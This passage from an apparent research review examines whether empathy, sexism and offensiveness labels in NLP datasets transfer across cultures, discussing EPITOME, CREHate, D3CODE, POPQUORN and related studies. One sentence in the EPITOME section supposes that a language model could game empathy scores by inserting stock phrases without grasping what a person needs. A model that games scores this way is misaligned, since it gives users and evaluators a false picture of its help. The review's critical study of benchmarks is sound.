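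Other disagreements are unrelated to this dispute. EXIST and EDOS label complaints about sexism differently because their designers set different tasks. Raters also changed their own answers in about 7% of cases when Bazaid and Zubiaga showed them a comment a second time.

Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have raters from each country judge some of the comments from the other two, as researchers have already done with hate speech. Asking each rater to explain a comment before labelling it would make the results easier to interpret. If Saudi and Egyptian raters explain a comment differently, they disagree about usage, and local knowledge can help. If they explain it the same way but label it differently, they disagree about how women ought to be treated, which more labels won't settle.

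## Empathy: what the ratings record and whether they fit other cultures

Empathy datasets differ in whose empathy they measure, whereas sexism datasets differ in what they count as sexist but always have raters judge somebody else's text. In *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) asked people how they themselves felt after reading the news. In EPITOME, a scheme from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020), trained raters judge the wording of replies to people in distress. EmpatheticDialogues, which Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, consists of conversations that crowd workers wrote and has no empathy ratings.

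| | News reactions | EPITOME | EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,860 messages | 10,143 pairs of a post and a reply | 24,850 conversations |
| Source of the labels | 372 readers rating themselves | eight trained freelancers | 810 crowd workers, as writers |
| Country | not stated | not stated | United States |
| Scale | 1 to 7 for empathy and for distress | 0 to 2 on each of three mechanisms | one of 32 emotion words |

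### Readers' reports of their own feelings

Buechel and colleagues wanted to know what the writer of a text felt, and considered other people's guesses weak evidence of it. Two psychology undergraduates collected 418 news articles likely to evoke empathy, and workers on Mechanical Turk each read five of them. After each article, they rated how well 14 words described their feelings. Six words, including "warm", "tender" and "moved", make up the empathy score, and eight, including "troubled" and "upset", make up the distress score. The workers then wrote a message about the article as if to friends.

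Only the writer can report their own feelings, so there is no majority vote or inter-annotator agreement. The researchers instead split the words on each scale at random into two halves, and the scores for the halves correlated at 0.88 for empathy and 0.92 for distress. People answered similar items consistently, but this doesn't show that readers in another country would use "tender", or the upper end of a seven-point scale, in the same way.

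The best of three small models predicted the empathy scores from the messages with a correlation of 0.40, which accounts for 16% of the variation. Inconsistent ratings can't explain much of the rest. The models of 2018 were weak, but people may also leave much of what they feel out of a short message. Choi and colleagues used this dataset for SocKET's empathy tasks, so a model can lose points there for missing feelings that the writer didn't express.

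The choice of stories can also affect the ratings. After reading about a man who had destroyed Donald Trump's star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame, one reader wrote a response mocking him and reported the lowest possible empathy. A reader in another country might have no feelings about the story either way.

### Replies that put empathy into words

For EPITOME, Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales from face-to-face therapy to short written replies. The replies came from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental-health forums on Reddit. Raters scored three ways of communicating empathy, each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The examples in the table are replies to "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

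| Mechanism | Weak | Strong | Replies scoring 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 44% |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | 29% |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 24% |

A reply gets the top score for emotional reaction only if it states the replier's feeling outright. Just 6% of the replies on these platforms did so.

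The researchers hired the raters through Upwork, a freelancing site. They trained them by phone, gave them feedback on 50 to 100 posts each, and dropped two candidates after checking their first 20 answers. The average kappa of 0.69 is high for judgements of empathy, but, as with EDOS, it comes from people trained to apply one set of rules.

Some evidence suggests that the scale captures something people in distress value. Sharma and colleagues trained a model on the ratings and used it to score 235,000 interactions on TalkLife. People were 79% more likely to start following someone whose reply scored at least 1 in total than someone whose reply scored 0. TalkLife has users around the world, but the study doesn't break this result down by country.

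For EmpatheticDialogues, each worker picked an emotion word from a few options, described a time they had felt that way, and then told another worker about it in a short text chat. The listener saw neither the word nor the description. Rashkin and colleagues train models on the listeners' replies. They define empathetic responding as understanding and acknowledging the feelings the other person implies.

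Listeners usually acknowledged feelings with a few stock phrases. When the speaker's emotion word was "sad", the content words listeners used most were "sorry", "oh" and "hear". For "proud", they were "that's", "great" and "good". Some of this may reflect a few people's habits, since half the workers took part in eight conversations or fewer while the average was 61. The setup also encouraged such replies, because a stranger in a text chat can do little except say something kind, and speakers started from a named emotion, so listeners always had a feeling to acknowledge.

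### Two replies to one post

Suppose someone writes, "I keep having panic attacks since my mother went into hospital." One person replies, "That must be frightening. I feel so sad for you." Another replies, "I'll leave dinner at your door at seven." The table applies EPITOME's written rules to both replies, though raters might decide differently.

| Mechanism | Names the feelings | Offers dinner |
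|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Interpretation | 2 | 0 |
| Exploration | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 6 | 4 | 0 or 1 |

The first reply says what the poster probably feels and what the replier feels, so it gets full marks on two mechanisms. The second is harder to score because the rules don't mention offers of help. Replies that contain only advice or only facts score 0, but an offer is neither, and a rater could decide that it hints at concern, which is worth 1. The second reply doesn't describe the poster's feelings or ask about them. Sharma and colleagues write that even "Do you want to talk?" doesn't count as exploration.

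Adding "That must be frightening" to the offer of dinner would raise its score by two points. The first reply's score would stay the same if it also offered dinner, because it already has the maximum for emotional reaction.

The first reply also fits Rashkin and colleagues' definition better, since it acknowledges a feeling. An outside reader can't score either reply with Buechel and colleagues' method, because the two repliers would have to rate their own feelings. The one who cooks might well report more empathy than the one who writes two sentences.

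EPITOME's emphasis on wording makes sense for TalkLife, where the people replying are mostly strangers who couldn't help in person. It is less suitable for measuring empathy in general, since even a chatbot can offer practical help, such as drafting a message to the poster's employer.

The emphasis on wording also makes the score easy to raise. Sharma and colleagues asked three computer science students with no training in counselling to rewrite replies that their model had scored low. With feedback that included sample phrases such as "This must be terrible", the students raised the average total from 0.8 to 3.0. One of them changed "Days end, tomorrow is a fresh start" to "I'm sorry that today sucks, but tomorrow is a fresh start." The new version is kinder, but a language model could learn to add such phrases without getting better at working out what a person needs.

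### Noticing a need before anyone mentions it

If Japanese readers saw more empathy in the dinner than American readers did, EPITOME scores would match Japanese readers' judgments less well. Research on politeness gives some reason to expect this difference between readers and some reason to doubt it.

Saeko Fukushima and Michael Haugh studied how speakers of Japanese and Chinese understand attentiveness, empathy and anticipatory inference (guessing what someone needs before they say it). They presented the work at a conference in 2012 and published *The Role of Emic Understandings in Theorizing Im/politeness* in 2014. ("Emic" refers to how members of a culture understand something in their own terms.) In *An Attentiveness Perspective in Metapragmatics of Im/politeness*, Fukushima (2013) reports that the conference results showed that all three are important in Japanese culture, but adds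 that other cultures, such as those of Greece and Turkey, have them too.

Fukushima defines attentiveness as making an offer in response to a person's words, behaviour or situation, before the person asks. For example, a student notices that the person next to her in class has no pen, infers that he needs one to take notes, and lends him hers, perhaps without speaking. He may be grateful or may find her meddlesome, so attentiveness can fail even when the helper means well.

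The usual Japanese word for empathy is *omoiyari*. Some scholars include helpful action in its meaning, but Fukushima uses it only for thinking about another person's feelings, needs and wishes, and calls the action that may follow "attentiveness". If *omoiyari* includes action, leaving dinner at the door could be a very good example of empathy. EPITOME's third mechanism might also work differently. In the Japanese ideal that Fukushima describes, people know what others want without being told, so a direct question about someone's feelings might suggest that the asker had failed to notice them.

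*Omoiyari* also fits poorly with the scale that Buechel and colleagues used. On that scale, empathy is a warm feeling towards a person who is suffering, and "catching" their pain counts as distress. Fukushima quotes the anthropologist Takie Lebra, whose definition of *omoiyari* includes experiencing another person's pleasure or pain oneself. Someone who felt *omoiyari* in this sense might therefore get a high distress score. Sharing in good news would hardly register, because the researchers chose to study only reactions to need or suffering.

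A 1998 survey by Catherine Travis, which Fukushima also cites, provides the best-known figures on the value of *omoiyari*. It asked 50 Japanese and 60 Anglo-Australians to list ten words for the personal qualities they valued most. Nearly 70% of the Japanese listed *omoiyari*. None of the Australians listed "empathic", and possible translations such as "kind", "caring" and "considerate" were listed by under 20%. Part of this difference may come from vocabulary, because *omoiyari* is an everyday word and "empathic" is not, and English speakers who value the same quality can choose among several words.

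In several studies of British, Swiss, American and Japanese participants, Fukushima found few differences between countries in how people showed or judged attentiveness. For *Emic Understandings of Attentiveness and its Related Concepts among American Students* (2020), Fukushima interviewed ten women at the University of California and compared them with Japanese women of the same age. All ten Americans said they tried to infer what other people needed, and most considered attentiveness important. Fewer Americans than Japanese valued empathy, which one of the Americans attributed to American individualism. The participants were few and all young female students, so the study can't establish that the two countries agree, but it doesn't support the idea that only Japanese people care about unspoken needs.

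The low score for the dinner may therefore be a problem in the United States too. In all these studies, researchers asked people what they value or how they judge attentive behaviour, not how much empathy they see in a written reply. To find out whether EPITOME's rules are specific to one culture, researchers could show the two replies to Americans and Japanese who haven't learned the rules. If both groups rated the dinner high in empathy, the definition would be too narrow for both.

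### The same prompts in English and Ukrainian

*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026), the most direct recent test of empathy across languages, examines replies written by models. Chorna used GPT-4o to write 500 messages in the voice of people affected by a crisis, 100 each about stress, panic, loneliness, internal displacement and tension. Each message exists in English and Ukrainian, mainly through machine translation, and a native Ukrainian speaker checked 75 of them. Three models replied to every message in both languages.

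One native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English rated 300 of the 3,000 replies on a scale of 1 to 5. For empathy, the criterion was whether the reply correctly identified the person's emotional state and responded suitably without relying on clichés. Three other models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) rated the replies as a jury.

| Model | Human rater: English | Human rater: Ukrainian | AI jury: English | AI jury: Ukrainian |
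|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.44 | 2.72 | 3.49 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70 | 2.58 | 3.62 | 3.38 |

The human rater's scores put the three models in the opposite order in Ukrainian from their order in English. This is evidence against assuming that the most empathetic model in English is also the most empathetic elsewhere, but it is limited. Three models would come out in reverse order one time in six by chance, and one person gave all the human scores.

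Unnatural language may be one reason for the drops in empathy. The rater's scores for how natural the language sounded fell from 3.92 in English to 2.16 in Ukrainian for Llama and from 3.56 to 2.70 for Gemini, while DeepSeek's stayed at 3.44. Chorna mentions translated phrases and overly formal wording in Llama's Ukrainian replies. Stiff language can make a reply seem cold even if it fits Ukrainian norms of support, so the study can't show whether a model lost empathy points because it writes Ukrainian poorly or because it misunderstands Ukrainians.

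Chorna suggests that DeepSeek may be stable because it sends different inputs to different specialised parts of its network. But Chorna describes Gemini's design as similar, and Gemini's scores fell.

The AI jury's empathy scores were only slightly lower in Ukrainian than in English, falling by 0.10 for Gemini and 0.24 for Llama, while the human rater's fell by 0.72 and 1.12. The jury also scored both models higher in Ukrainian for how well their replies suited the user's culture, while the rater scored them much lower. Anyone relying on this jury's scores would have concluded that empathy carries over well.

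Across individual replies, the AI jury's empathy scores correlated with the human rater's at only 0.20. Chorna concludes that AI judges can't replace people for this purpose. The judges may have missed what Ukrainians notice, but a second Ukrainian might also have agreed only weakly with the first. Because the study had only one human rater, it can't compare the 0.20 with the level of agreement between people.

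### Recognising and expressing emotions in other cultures

Other studies cover parts of empathy, such as knowing how somebody is likely to feel. *CULEMO* (2025) tests whether models can predict emotional reactions in several cultures, using labels that native annotators from each culture gave to the same events. The prompts tell the model which country it lives in and are written in English, Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi or Spanish. All the models reached reasonable accuracy with English prompts. The language of the prompt significantly affected accuracy even when the event and country stayed the same, as it also did when researchers translated the taarof scenarios into Persian. In *CULEMO*, the effect was generally smaller for proprietary models than for open ones.

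Expressing emotion towards others is a different skill. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' answers with those of people in the United States, Mexico and Chile and found only a limited match, even for European Americans. The models therefore weren't simply reproducing the emotional norms of the best-documented group. The study also found that prompting in Spanish may worsen the match with Latin Americans, so a team that translates a support chatbot into Spanish can't assume it will express emotions as its users do.

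How people phrase support also depends on who is talking to whom. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which the right conversational style depends on the situation, the relationship and the culture. Culturally diverse raters provided the labels. Leading models of the time had difficulty adapting their style. But the benchmark covers style in general, and a model could choose a suitable style without understanding how the other person feels.

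In interviews for *The Typing Cure* (2024), some people who use chatbots for support said the advice often felt like a translation of stereotypically American responses. They sometimes welcomed this, particularly when the topic carried a stigma in their own culture, but found it unhelpful in moments of need. A benchmark that scores only how well replies match local norms could therefore give lower scores to some replies that users prefer.

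### What has not been tested

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six western European countries for *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026). The share who had used language models for emotional support ranged from 20% to 59% across the countries. These rates don't show whether users found the replies empathetic, and the survey included no country outside the West.

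Most tests of emotional-support chatbots are still in English. *EMPATH* (2026), a multilingual safety test for these chatbots, quotes the developers of the largest earlier benchmark in the field, who describe their own as "constrained to English one-turn dialogues". EMPATH tests whether a chatbot behaves safely towards a vulnerable user, so a chatbot could pass without sounding warm.

There is little direct evidence on whether empathy labels transfer between cultures. Researchers have compared models' replies in two languages, models' predictions of emotion in several cultures, and people's accounts of what empathy means. None of these studies had raters from different countries score the same replies for empathy, though researchers have done this for irony.

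EPITOME would be the easiest of the three resources to test this way, because its posts and replies already exist and new raters could score them with or without the training. Testing EmpatheticDialogues would require pairs of people elsewhere to hold new conversations. Some of the pairs should preferably be friends, who can offer more than sympathy.

The news reactions are the hardest case. Japanese raters who read the messages could judge only how much empathy the writers seemed to feel, which is not what the dataset measures. A Japanese version would need Japanese readers, stories that matter to them and a scale in Japanese. With so many changes, a different score could have almost any cause.

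## Offensive language: the same text judged in several countries

Research on offensive language avoids much of this difficulty because several teams have asked people in different countries the same question about the same texts. The results matter for SocKET, whose overall score depends heavily on offensiveness. Two of the teams reused the kind of material SocKET draws on, namely posts from Social Bias Frames and comments released by Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

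### Five countries that use English

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. People in the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa and Singapore labelled each post "hate" or "non-hate". 980 of the posts come from Social Bias Frames. The other 600 are Reddit and YouTube comments, 150 from each country except the US. The researchers found these comments by searching for groups and insults that local people had suggested.

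Five people per country judged each post, and the majority answer became that country's label. Raters all read the same definition of hate speech and were told to consider how people of their own nationality would see the post, so the labels partly reflect what raters believe about their compatriots.

The labels from all five countries matched on 56% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 26%. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 79% of posts, with the highest agreement between Australia and Britain (84%) and the lowest between Singapore and South Africa (74%).

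Most of this disagreement would have occurred without any national differences. Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 ratings of each post and drew two random panels of five from them. These mixed panels disagreed on 19% of posts, compared with 21% for the average pair of countries. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of country, because differences between countries also add noise to the mixed panels. Two panels from the same country would make a better baseline, but CREHate has only one panel per country. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the disagreement between Singapore and South Africa. Their agreement was seven percentage points below the random average, which varied by less than one point from draw to draw.

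Lee and colleagues also report that the more two countries' cultures differed on an index of national values, the less the countries agreed (a correlation of −0.66). This result depends heavily on Singapore, whose distance from the other four countries ranges from 2.2 to 3.8, while all other pairs are less than 0.5 apart. Of those four countries, South Africa is the closest to Singapore but agrees with it least.

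The national panels differed in ways other than nationality. The last two columns of the table show how often GPT-4 matched each country's labels when given the same definition of hate speech.

| Country | Platform | Raters in their twenties | Agreement within the country (alpha) | GPT-4, all posts | GPT-4, posts with unanimous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mechanical Turk | 3% | 0.46 | 81% | 95% |
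| Britain | Prolific | 28% | 0.43 | 80% | 94% |
| Australia | Prolific | 52% | 0.41 | 78% | 94% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 73% | 0.35 | 78% | 93% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 60% | 0.34 | 75% | 87% |

The Singaporean raters were younger than the American ones and came from a different platform. Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of age, so age is less likely to explain the difference in ratings, but they couldn't separate the effect of country from that of platform.

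### Why the countries disagreed

Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned a likely cause to each. The researchers didn't ask the raters for their reasons, so the figures describe the posts better than they describe the raters' thinking. Before discussing their answers, the two readers agreed with a kappa of 0.56. They attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 38% to subjectivity. The most common specific cause was sarcasm, as in a post asking whether gay people's cards are "sparkly". Next came "personal bias", a label they gave to posts on divisive topics because raters were likely to have opinions about them.

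Some posts required local knowledge. One mentions the repeal of "377A", a Singaporean law against sex between men, without explaining it. A rater elsewhere could misjudge this post even if they had the same idea of hate speech as a Singaporean rater.

Countries agreed less on the locally collected posts (76%) than on those from Social Bias Frames (80%). Local material may bring out cultural differences, but the selection also favoured disputed posts. Two local people had rated each candidate beforehand, and the researchers chose a third of the final posts from those on which the two disagreed.

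### Which country's labels models matched

GPT-4 matched American labels best and Singaporean ones worst. The gap was larger on posts where all five raters within a country agreed, so noisier labels from Singapore can't explain it. But British raters showed a similar pattern, matching the American labels on about 82% of posts and the Singaporean ones on about 77%.

Some older and smaller models didn't show this pattern. GPT-3.5 matched British labels best and South African ones worst, and two open models, Orca 2 and Flan-T5, showed no significant gap between countries on the full set. Naming the country in GPT-4's prompt didn't help. With "in Singapore" in the prompt, its agreement with Singaporean labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%. All these models are several generations old.

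An experiment with a small model, Twitter-RoBERTa, gives some evidence that labels from one country help predict labels from another. When Lee and colleagues trained it on all five countries' labels, with a tag naming the country, it predicted each country's labels 2 to 6 points better than when trained on that country's labels alone. The combined training set had five times as many labels, and the test set had fewer than 250 posts, but foreign labels would hardly have helped if the countries had little in common.

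### Eight regions, three raters each

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments from the Jigsaw collections on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own.

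Davani and colleagues measured how much raters agreed with others in their region and divided this by how much they agreed with raters from other regions. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared regional view.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
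| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| India and Singapore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| China, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The ratios for the first three regions are statistically convincing, but even there people agreed only slightly more with others from their own region than with outsiders. The researchers also sorted people into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The ratios for these groups ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, so one moral group was more distinctive than any region, while others had no shared view. This only partly supports the claim in Xu and Jurgens' survey that moral values matter more than geography.

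With agreement this low, three raters say little about a region. If α is the agreement between single raters, the averages of two panels of *n* raters from the same population should correlate at about

*r* = *n*α / (1 + (*n* − 1)α).

For three North Americans, with α = 0.14, this gives 0.33. Davani and colleagues present comments on which the regions split evenly, including one about transgender athletes that North Americans found offensive and Western Europeans did not. With three raters per region and thousands of comments, some such splits will occur by chance.

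The choice of comments also increased disagreement. Half came from those with middling toxicity scores in the original data, and another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. Regions disagreed most about this second group, so the figures don't show how often people would disagree about ordinary posts.

All participants came from an online panel and described their English as highly proficient, which leaves out most people in several of the countries. They could answer that they didn't understand a comment. North Americans, Western Europeans and people in Oceania did so for 6% of comments, compared with 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans are unlikely to have understood English comments less well than Japanese readers did, so participants in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa may have been more reluctant to admit confusion. If so, some of their ratings are guesses.

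### Volunteers from 87 countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked whose judgements existing datasets and models match. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In one task, volunteers rated 300 texts from Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset whose original raters were mostly British. In the other, they rated how socially acceptable an action was in each of 300 situations from Social Chemistry, whose original raters were mostly American. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each text and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels and with models' output.

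| Where volunteers had lived longest | Hate-speech ratings | Correlation with Dynahate | Correlation of GPT-4 with hate-speech ratings | Correlation with Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| "Confucian" countries | 154 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| "African Islamic" countries | 234 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
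| Latin America | 65 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, young and college-educated people. The Dynahate column appears to show the same pattern, but differences in group size could explain some of it. English speakers gave about 13 ratings per text, while most other groups gave one or none. An average of 13 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, and noise lowers correlations.

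By the formula above, an alpha of 0.40, the figure for English-speaking countries, gives an average of 13 raters a reliability of 0.90 and a single rater a reliability of 0.40. Correlations with an outside measure shrink with the square root of reliability, so a group with the same views but one rater per text would have a correlation of about 0.70 × √(0.40/0.90) = 0.47. The Confucian group's figure is also 0.47, so it is no evidence of different views. The lower figures for other regions may reflect real differences, but raters in these groups also agreed less with each other, which would reduce their correlations further.

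People whose first language wasn't English gave 1,020 hate-speech ratings, enough for a fairer comparison. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with Dynahate, compared with 0.70 for native speakers. After correcting for noise, the figures are roughly 0.62 and 0.74. Some of the remaining gap may come from misreading English.

GPT-4 correlated more strongly with the Confucian group than with English speakers, though with so few ratings this could be chance. On social acceptability, the Confucian group matched the mostly American labels almost exactly as well as English speakers did, which is good evidence that those labels transfer for that task. Small groups can also produce misleadingly high correlations. The highest correlation with Dynahate for any region, 0.77 for people living in "West South Asia", was based on 21 ratings.

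### Differences within the United States

If people in one country differ as much as people in different countries, nationality may matter less than these studies suggest. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. On scales from 1 to 5, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and 506 rated how polite 3,718 emails were. The emails were either from the energy company Enron or politer versions that other participants had written.

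The table shows the estimated difference in ratings between two groups who read the same text, allowing for the other characteristics.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, compared with Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Hispanic raters, compared with Asian raters | −0.41 | +0.06 |
| White raters, compared with Asian raters | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
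| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Black raters found the same comments more offensive than other groups did, and the same emails more polite. Education affected ratings of politeness but not of offensiveness, and men and women differed little on either. So a "US label" depends on which Americans supplied it, which is a problem for benchmarks whose raters were simply "US residents".

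The regression allows for differences between texts but not between individual raters. It treats 50 ratings by one person as if 50 people had given them, which exaggerates the certainty of the results. A few unusually lenient people in a small group could produce a large difference that looks highly significant.

Pei and Jurgens also correlated their ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, so they infer that the original raters were probably white. Group size could again explain the difference. Pei and Jurgens report an alpha of 0.29. At that value, if six of a comment's nine or so raters were white and one was Black, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.42 for the Black rater even when the two groups have identical views.

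### Predicting one person's answer

Attempts to predict individual ratings pose a stronger challenge. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) named their paper *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each rater, which could learn that person's habits. They then added layers shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation.

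Adding group layers to a model that had learned from each person's own ratings made no significant difference. For men's ratings, the score (an average of two F-scores) was 68.0 without the group layers, 67.7 with them, and 67.6 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random as a control.

The sequel, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), used a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. It gave the model the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the rater's ID number. Demographics improved predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Giving the model both worked no better than giving it the ID number without demographics.

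The small gain from demographics came mainly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, whose profile was enough to identify them individually. For raters the model had never seen, adding demographics gave no better predictions than the text alone. The irony competition did not test models on unseen raters.

These results can't show that nationality adds nothing, because neither study included country among the characteristics, and the 2023 study had only American raters.

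*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Its model sends each rating through different subnetworks depending on the rater's demographics. The model beat all the competing systems for every demographic group on the toxicity data from which the 2023 study had drawn its sample, and for most groups on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. It did less well on politeness, where raters agree more. But the systems differed in several ways besides their use of demographics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demographics. A control with randomly assigned groups, as in the 2023 study, tests that effect more directly.

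### How a small difference can change many labels

The two sets of findings are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose people in countries A and B, which have equal populations, rate 100 posts. On 80 posts, 80% of people in both countries give the same answer. The other 20 posts are borderline. Strict people call a borderline post offensive 85% of the time, and lenient people do so 15% of the time. In A, 60% of people are strict, and in B, 40%. The share who call a borderline post offensive is therefore

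A: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57%

B: 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 43%.

If everyone voted, the countries would have opposite gold labels on all 20 borderline posts.

Yet a person's country explains only about 2% of the variation in answers to a borderline post. Across both countries, half of all answers are "offensive", which gives a variance of 0.25. Each country's share of "offensive" answers differs from the overall average by 0.07, and 0.07² / 0.25 is about 2%. The next table shows how often someone could correctly predict a random person's answers to the 100 posts.

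| What the predictor knows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The post | 74% |
| The post and the person's country | 75% |
| The post and whether the person is strict | 81% |
| All three | 81% |

Adding a person's country to the predictor raises accuracy by about one point, and by nothing if the predictor already includes whether the person is strict. Orlikowski and colleagues found the same for demographic groups. Country nevertheless reverses a fifth of the gold labels in this example.

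Small panels would barely detect the difference. Two panels of five, one from A and one from B, would disagree on 19% of the 100 posts, while two panels from A would disagree on 18%. The real gap in CREHate is also small, 21% compared with 19%, and national majorities could likewise differ on more posts than it suggests. Finding those posts would require many more raters per country.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (October 2026). They used D3CODE, POPQUORN and DICES, the last of which covers the safety of chatbot conversations. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in answers to the same text in D3CODE, or more than 2.6% in the other two datasets. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people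 from different groups.

The researchers then had language models predict each rater's answer, with and without a demographic profile. They also averaged the predictions to estimate what share of all raters found a text offensive. In the version shown here, the model had to reason about how the profile might affect the rater's answer.

| Models | Profile | Accuracy for individuals | Squared error for the share of all raters |
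|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | no | 0.587 | 0.191 |
| Prompted | yes | 0.588 | 0.128 |
| Trained | no | 0.583 | 0.120 |
| Trained | yes | 0.565 | 0.075 |

Profiles didn't reduce the error for individuals but greatly reduced it for the whole panel. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging reduces the effect of personal quirks. If these have variance σ², they add only σ²/*n* to the error for a panel of *n* people, while differences between groups remain.

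Part of the improvement may come simply from varying the input. Without profiles, a model receives the same input for every rater, so its average tends towards 0 or 1. With profiles, it gives a mixture of answers, which will usually be closer to a divided panel even if the profiles contain no useful information. The profiles also improved the models' estimates of what people in general would think, which shouldn't depend on whose profile the model is given. Shuffling the profiles among raters would show how much of the gain comes from knowledge of groups.

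A developer who wants to know how a model would score against Singaporean labels therefore needs a large Singaporean panel, because even a small average difference can reverse borderline labels. But a developer trying to predict what one Singaporean user finds offensive will learn more from that user's earlier answers.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

All the cross-national studies sort people by country or groups of countries. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They reviewed 20 benchmarks related to culture, including Social Bias Frames and Social Chemistry but not CREHate or D3CODE. They describe nation states as political constructs shaped by migration and history, so people in one country need not share one culture. They also object to letting a few raters represent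 a group and to treating a majority vote as its shared norm, because they see disagreement as an ordinary part of cultural life.

Both criticisms apply to CREHate and D3CODE. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian communities may judge differently, but they use a single majority label for all Singaporean annotators. D3CODE groups Singapore with India in an "Indian Cultural Sphere" and Vietnam with Japan in a "Sinosphere". Davani and colleagues concede that the countries they chose don't fully represent the regions. These groupings may partly explain the low agreement within some regions.

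The criticism affects how to interpret the results more than whether they are real. Combining several cultures within a country will often hide differences, so a gap that remains is still a gap between the two panels, and it matters to a company that has to moderate posts in both countries. But attributing the gap to culture requires ruling out differences in age, platform, education and command of English, and none of these studies does that fully.

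Annotators from groups smaller and more specific than a nationality don't necessarily agree more. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge tweets containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement was very low, with alphas of 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur. Only 21 people took part, and the tweets often gave no clue about who had written them, which matters a great deal for a reclaimed slur. Still, the raters agreed less than the national panels in CREHate did on hate speech.

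AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend involving communities in designing and checking benchmarks, and asking people to explain their ratings. Explanations would have been especially useful in CREHate, where the researchers had to guess why Singaporeans and South Africans disagreed.

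## Many languages at once: whether English scores predict scores elsewhere

CREHate and D3CODE changed the raters but kept all the texts in English, so their results don't show whether a model that does well in English will do as well in Hindi or Korean. Multilingual benchmarks test this more directly, but most change the texts and raters along with the language.

### SPARROW: 169 datasets in 64 languages

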